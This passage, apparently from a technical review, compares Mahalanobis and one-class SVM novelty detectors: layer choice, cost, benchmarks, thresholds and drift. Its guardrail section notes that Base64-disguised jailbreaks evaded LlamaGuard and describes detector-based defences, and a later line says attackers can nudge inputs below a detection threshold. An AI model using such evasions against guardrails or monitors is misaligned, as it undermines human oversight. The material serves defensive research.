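A detector that uses only the penultimate layer works with one vector and needs no layer weights. In the 2018 weighted sum of layer scores, those weights depended heavily on the examples used for tuning. Müller and Hein also used this layer alone to get their strong ImageNet results with large pretrained models. A network that separates 1,000 classes must retain much more information near its output than an X-ray classifier with two classes.

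*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) compared layers across seven kinds of pretrained image model. Most models did best at or near the final layer, and no set of layers worked well for every dataset. The researchers scored inputs by softmax confidence rather than distance, and they passed intermediate features through a final head trained for the last layer, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage. Earlier layers might do better with a Mahalanobis score refitted at each layer.

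Choosing layers without novel examples is possible but unreliable. Meza De la Jara and colleagues pick the combination of layers whose scores on ID images are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of a histogram. But a score that was the same for every input would be perfectly concentrated and detect nothing. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to medical image models. On near-OOD tissue images, the rule lowered AUROC from 50.5% with the final layer alone to 29.1%. On brain scans, changing the number of histogram bins moved AUROC by up to 19.3 points. The paper's own version, which averages over several bin counts, reached 54.6% on the tissue images, barely better than chance. On a different model, it lowered AUROC from 52.7% with the final layer to 36.4%.

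Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, instead choose a layer based on neural collapse. At each layer they measure what share of the total variance lies within classes, and how accurately the nearest class mean predicts the label. They take the most accurate layer at which the within-class share is still above 20%. This needs ID labels but no novel inputs. The rule has a clear rationale for classifiers that have collapsed, though the 20% cut-off is a convention. A layer that meets it may still have lost the information that distinguishes novel inputs from ID ones.

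### Which novelty shows at which depth

Texture, noise and image corruption tend to show up in early or middle layers, and new object classes in the last ones. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On four layers of an ImageNet vision transformer, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a feature vector as a code with few nonzero entries. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its code and the average code of its predicted class, averaged over the layers.

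Taking one layer at a time, surface textures and corrupted ImageNet photographs were easier to detect in earlier layers, and NINCO's new object classes at the final one. The AUROCs for the full method and for two final-layer scores, in per cent, follow the same division:

| Novel data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Sparse codes, four layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
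| NINCO | 86.4 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| Textures | 89.3 | 89.3 | 95.3 |
| MNIST digits | 93.8 | 91.4 | 98.6 |

The four-layer method only matched the relative Mahalanobis score on new object classes. Its gains on textures and digits may come from both the sparse codes and the extra layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that using intermediate layers also improved a nearest-neighbour detector, but it did not improve the relative Mahalanobis score and in some cases made it worse.

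Using more layers can also improve detection of some kinds of novel input while worsening detection of others. With a CLIP model, Meza De la Jara and colleagues' combination of layers cut FPR95 on textures from 57.3% to 25.5% but raised it on SUN, a set of photographed scenes, from 37.4% to 45.6%.

The link between the type of novelty and the best layer is only a tendency. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes in different styles, such as drawings and sculptures, yet Karmacharya and colleagues detected it best at the final layer. Artefacts are the hardest type to match to a layer. Grey squares were detected in early layers and pacemakers in late ones, so a developer who doesn't know which artefact to expect can't choose the layer in advance.

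## One-class SVM and Mahalanobis scores compared, and their use

Although the one-class SVM draws a boundary and the Mahalanobis score measures a distance, they can become nearly the same detector when the features are suitably rescaled.

### The RBF kernel on whitened features

Whitening rescales the features so that their covariance is the identity matrix. With μ₀ and T for the overall mean and covariance of the training vectors, the whitened version of x is

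x̃ = T^(−1/2) (x − μ₀).

As Bolluyt and Comaniciu note, Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after whitening. The RBF kernel on whitened vectors is therefore

k(x̃, ỹ) = exp(−γ (x − y)ᵀ T⁻¹ (x − y)).

With a wide kernel, the first-order expansion from the section on the SVM applies, and the detector ranks inputs by their distance from a weighted centre c. If ν is close to 1, c is close to the mean, which whitening has moved to zero, so the ranking is close to that given by ‖x̃‖², the marginal Mahalanobis score. The match is looser when ν is small, because a few extreme vectors determine c.

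If the features follow a single Gaussian, the kernel doesn't even need to be wide. At ν = 1 the SVM's score is the average similarity to the training points, and for a very large training set this average is

(1 + 2γ)^(−D/2) exp(−γ S_marg(x) / (1 + 2γ)).

The one-class SVM score falls as the marginal Mahalanobis score rises, whatever the value of γ, so both detectors rank all inputs in the same order. In practice, the kernel width matters because real training sets are finite and real features form clusters.

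The two-class example has two clusters, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The table gives the average similarity after whitening, again for a very large training set and ν = 1. A lower similarity means a more novel input.

| Point | Marginal score | Similarity, γ = 0.01 | Similarity, γ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (0, 0) | 0 | 0.980 | 0.022 |
| B (3, 1) | 25.9 | 0.760 | 0.000001 |
| C (2, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.967 | 0.053 |

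Like the marginal score, the SVM at γ = 0.01 wrongly rates A, which lies in the gap between the classes, as the most normal of the three points. At γ = 5, and without using labels, it rates both A and B as more novel than C, an ordinary member of the second class. But A still doesn't stand out strongly, since about one in nine class members has a lower similarity. With the class-conditional score, which uses labels, only about 1% of a class's members have a larger distance than A.

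The two detectors also differ in the shapes of the regions they can accept. A class-conditional Mahalanobis score accepts one ellipsoid around each class mean, all with the same shape and orientation. An SVM with a moderately narrow kernel can accept curved regions, or several separate regions of different shapes, but it needs enough training points to trace them. Getting enough points is easy with two features but not with 512.

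Standardising, which divides each feature by its standard deviation, is a common substitute for whitening but leaves the correlations in place. In the earlier example of a species that prefers warm, wet sites, an RBF kernel on standardised features would treat the warm, dry site as no further from the centre than the warm, wet one. Whitening corrects this, but it also lets any error in the smallest eigenvalues affect the SVM.

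### What each detector costs

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 512 features, a one-class SVM with ν = 0.05 keeps at least 2,500 support vectors.

| | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | One-class SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers stored | about 136,000 | at least 1.28 million |
| Multiplications to fit | about 7 billion | about 640 billion for the full similarity matrix |
| Multiplications per new image | about 270,000 | at least 1.28 million |
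| Settings | none, or a ridge | γ, ν and the scaling of the features |
| Adding a class | one new mean and a covariance update | a new fit on all the data |

Fitting the one-class SVM takes roughly n/D times as much computation as fitting the Mahalanobis score, where n is the number of training images and D is the number of features, so the gap widens as the training set grows. A solver that computes similarities only as needed can save part of this work. Random Fourier features avoid the similarity matrix altogether but introduce a random error.

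Scoring takes little computation compared with running the network. A ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications per image. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis score adds about six million. An SVM fitted to all of ImageNet at ν = 0.05 would have at least 64,000 support vectors and add about 130 million, or 3% of the network's total. Rajasekaran and colleagues say the matrix multiplications in earlier Mahalanobis detectors require a prohibitive amount of computation, but their main comparison is with the 2018 method. Most of that method's extra computation comes from its input step and its use of several layers, rather than from one multiplication at the penultimate layer.

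Adding a class to a single SVM requires all the old training vectors, because even those that were not support vectors could become so in the new fit. With a separate SVM for each class, only the new class needs fitting. Updating the Mahalanobis detector requires only the new class's vectors and the stored means, covariance and class sizes.

### Experiments that run both

NovelCraft, the dataset of images from a modified Minecraft, gives the most direct published scores. Feeney and colleagues compared an RBF one-class SVM with NDCC, a method that learns a Gaussian for each class while training the network and scores an image by its smallest Mahalanobis distance. Two further columns show how the detectors do at fixed thresholds, in per cent:

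| Detector | AUROC | Normal images accepted when 95% of novel ones are flagged | Novel images flagged when 80% of alarms are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDCC (Mahalanobis) | 74.5 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| ODIN | 70.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Autoencoder | 68.9 | 22.0 | 2.7 |
| One-class SVM | 58.4 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 55.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The Mahalanobis method, NDCC, leads the SVM by 16 points of AUROC, but the test was unequal. NDCC used class labels to shape its features and fit its Gaussians. The SVM used features from an ordinary fine-tuned classifier and no labels in its own fit. It was also fitted to only a small subset of the training images, and its features were not whitened. Only the tuning was the same, with both methods using the same validation images. The lead also disappears at the first of the two thresholds, where both methods would be unusable because they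 reject about nine in ten normal images.

Sohn and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2020 by fitting a single Gaussian and a one-class SVM to the same features, learned without labels. Neither method did better on every dataset.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two detectors fairly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) comes close to a fair comparison. It standardises embeddings from a network that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, then fits five detectors to them without labels, including a Mahalanobis score and a one-class SVM. The novel data are a separate benchmark and seven protein families held out of training. But for each novel set, the study reports only the detector with the highest AUROC, which ranged from 55.4% to 92.8%. Choosing the best detector for each set requires novel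 examples, so these figures are optimistic for anyone who must choose a detector beforehand. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also gives both detectors the same features, in this case activations from a language model, and no class labels. But its SVM uses standardised features while its Mahalanobis score uses the full covariance, so the comparison tests the effect of correlations between features as well as the choice of detector.

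The shortage is partly because the two methods belong to different research traditions. Mahalanobis scores usually appear in benchmarks of out-of-distribution detection for classifiers, and the one-class SVM in benchmarks of anomaly detection. For instance, *Text-ADBench* (2025) tests an RBF one-class SVM, isolation forests and nearest neighbours on language-model embeddings. *Anomaly Detection with Pre-trained CNN Features* (Mahjabin, 2026) compares the one-class SVM with principal component analysis, isolation forest and local outlier factor on features from a fine-tuned ResNet-50, but does not include a Mahalanobis score. In that study, feature quality mattered more than the choice among these detectors, and standardising gave the most consistent results.

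Pasarkar and Dieng offer indirect evidence. Their comparison on 148 embedding datasets includes two relevant detectors that don't use labels: kernel PCA, which is the closest method tested to a one-class SVM, and a Mahalanobis score based on a mixture of Gaussians. The Gaussian score had the second-best average rank of the twelve detectors, 3.8 against 4.7 for kernel PCA, but it beat kernel PCA in only 11 of the 20 combinations of dataset family and encoder. On the five text collections, which of the two did better depended on the encoder. Kernel PCA was ahead on all five with embeddings from RoBERTa, while the Gaussian score was ahead on four with embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

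### Their place among current detectors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give the broadest recent comparison across kinds of training. They tested 22 scores, half computed from the network's outputs and half from its penultimate-layer features. The networks were VGG-13s trained from scratch under three schemes and a fine-tuned vision transformer, with five runs of each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. For every combination, they identified the top group of scores, which a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

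On the VGG-13s, simple functions of the logits did best on near-OOD data. On more distant data, the best scores were those that compare a feature vector with class prototypes, decision boundaries or nearest neighbours. The plain Mahalanobis score seldom reached the top group. On far-OOD data, it did so mainly with networks trained by Deep Gamblers, a scheme that lets the classifier abstain at a penalty. Projecting the features onto their main directions of variance before scoring improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons on these networks, but never enough to put it in a top group.

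The scores ranked differently on the fine-tuned transformers. The normalised Mahalanobis score was one of several that did best on near-OOD inputs, while scores based on reconstruction errors did best on more distant ones. At middle distance, kernel PCA did best on three of the four datasets. The study did not test a one-class SVM, so this is only weak evidence that kernel methods can suit such features. On ImageNet, the normalised Mahalanobis score did best most often, which agrees with Müller and Hein's results on 44 networks. A Mahalanobis score therefore looks like a strong candidate for a large pretrained model and an ordinary baseline for a small convolutional network.

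COMBOOD, the 2026 hybrid by Rajasekaran and colleagues, adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour half uses L2-normalised penultimate-layer features. The other half records the largest and smallest value entering each activation layer, transforms these values to make their distributions more symmetric, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean without labels. Writing d_NN for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, d_M for the Mahalanobis distance and n for the number of features, the confidence score is, apart from a constant,

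−√n ln(d_NN) − ½ d_M².

A higher confidence means a more familiar input. Rajasekaran and colleagues avoid weights that the user must choose, but √n acts as a weight. With 512 features, a 10% larger neighbour distance lowers the confidence by 2.2, as much as a rise of 4.3 in the squared Mahalanobis distance does.

The AUROCs, in per cent, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, were:

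| Test | Mahalanobis half | Nearest-neighbour half | COMBOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

The Mahalanobis score was weaker on its own in every row, but adding it to the nearest-neighbour score helped in five of the six. It helped most on house numbers with a CIFAR-100 network, where it reached 98.8%, compared with 84.2% for nearest neighbours and 97.7% for the sum. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, it mostly added noise. The two scores also use different layers, so the gain may come as much from the earlier layers as from the second kind of distance. In a separate test on 500 document images, the hybrid misclassified 39 and nearest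 neighbours alone misclassified 79.

### Uses in guardrails and new domains

A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts before a language model receives them. It can fail on attacks unlike those in its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary test in which the guardrail LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of prompts disguised in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

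AdaptiveGuard is a small guardrail built on GPT-2 that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer, computes the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, and flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of the training scores. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request in one of ten ways, and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Scores based on energy, likelihood ratios and ensemble disagreement balanced these two rates less well.

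Some of that success may come from how the network was trained. Yang and colleagues used an extra loss on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts, so the network had already learned to set such prompts apart. They also limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are much longer, so length could account for some of the detections.

After each alarm, the system retrains a small part of the guardrail on the flagged prompt. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. That experiment used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. In deployment, the updates would also include false alarms, and someone would have to label them.

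*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) instead combines a guard model with separate detectors. Adding a Mahalanobis score and a perplexity score, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, raised the average share of misaligned cases caught by 7 percentage points and helped on every test set but one. The Mahalanobis score worked better on the activations of the trained guard model than on those of a pretrained model.

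ReMaD, the reduced-rank score by Bolluyt and Comaniciu, adapts a general image model to a new domain without retraining it. It computes class means and a covariance in one pass over labelled images from that domain, then uses the resulting distances both to classify images and to detect novel ones. These statistics take up 2 to 6 megabytes per dataset, so one model can serve many domains.

The hardest domain tested was MIDOG, a set of breast-cancer images with three classes of cells and tissue. Three CLIP-type models that matched images to written class names were right 22 to 31% of the time, no better than guessing. Using the new class means and covariance raised accuracy to between 81 and 84%. The comparison is uneven because the written names required no labelled images, so the gain measures what the labelled data add.

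ReMaD beat both Euclidean distance and the plain Mahalanobis score in 22 of 24 tests of novelty detection. On MIDOG, dropping the small components changed little, and most of the gain came from the covariance itself. With OpenAI's CLIP, the near-OOD AUROC was 60.0% for Euclidean distance and 88.1% for the plain Mahalanobis score.

### Thresholds, rare novelty and drift

AdaptiveGuard takes its threshold from the training data, at the 99th percentile, which should give false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts. But its reported precision and recall imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary test prompts, or 3.5%.

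More than half of the prompts in that test were jailbreaks, so the measured precision is higher than it would be in actual use. Suppose a company receives 100,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are novel attacks. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 96 attacks and 3,460 ordinary prompts, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. Even if the company lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and still caught 96 attacks, it would get about 100 false alarms a day, roughly half of all alarms. Precision figures from the molecular study are also inflated, because half of the inputs in its test sets are novel.

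Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of held-out data. With 25,000 ordinary inputs, a rate of 0.1% means 25 false alarms, give or take five. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses a Mahalanobis score with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to find faults in machines. It set its threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores from 120 reference records. The first version described this as a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the revised version calls it a target that may not hold for new normal records. The strictest threshold that 120 independent scores can support is the highest score. Even if none of the 120 records were used to fit the detector, a new normal record would exceed that threshold about once in 121 times, or 0.8%.

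A threshold that worked well stops working well when the data drift. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) fitted detectors to normal surveillance footage from one dataset and tested them on another. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis score fell from 70.4% to 49.7%, and that of a nearest-neighbour score from 70.7% to 50.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the frozen features, because two very different detectors failed together. But both detectors had also been fitted to different scenes from the ones they were tested on. The scores of about 70% came from fitting and testing on the same dataset, so refitting to normal footage from the new cameras could recover much of the loss.

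Drift can also make inputs look more normal. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, the Mahalanobis score did worse than chance at detecting brain recordings altered by a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes. Filtered recordings tended to score lower (more familiar) than untouched ones, so a threshold on high scores would miss them. Monitoring the whole distribution of scores, including for an unusual number of low ones, would be more likely to reveal such a change.

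Once an engineer has confirmed that conditions have changed, the Mahalanobis detector needs one pass over new normal data, and the SVM needs a new fit and perhaps a new γ. Someone should check the new data first, because automatically refitting either detector on recent inputs can make it classify novel inputs as normal. An attacker can also often find small changes to a novel input that bring its score below the threshold.

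Some systems don't need a threshold. *TrustMix* mixes the network's prediction with a cautious fallback prediction, and gives the fallback more weight as the Mahalanobis distance grows. For a network that predicts a number, the default fallback is a broad distribution around the average of its predictions on the training data. A small network learns how quickly to shift the weight, using only held-out ID data. Because those data cover a limited range of distances, the rate of the shift is extrapolated beyond that range, although its direction is still guaranteed.
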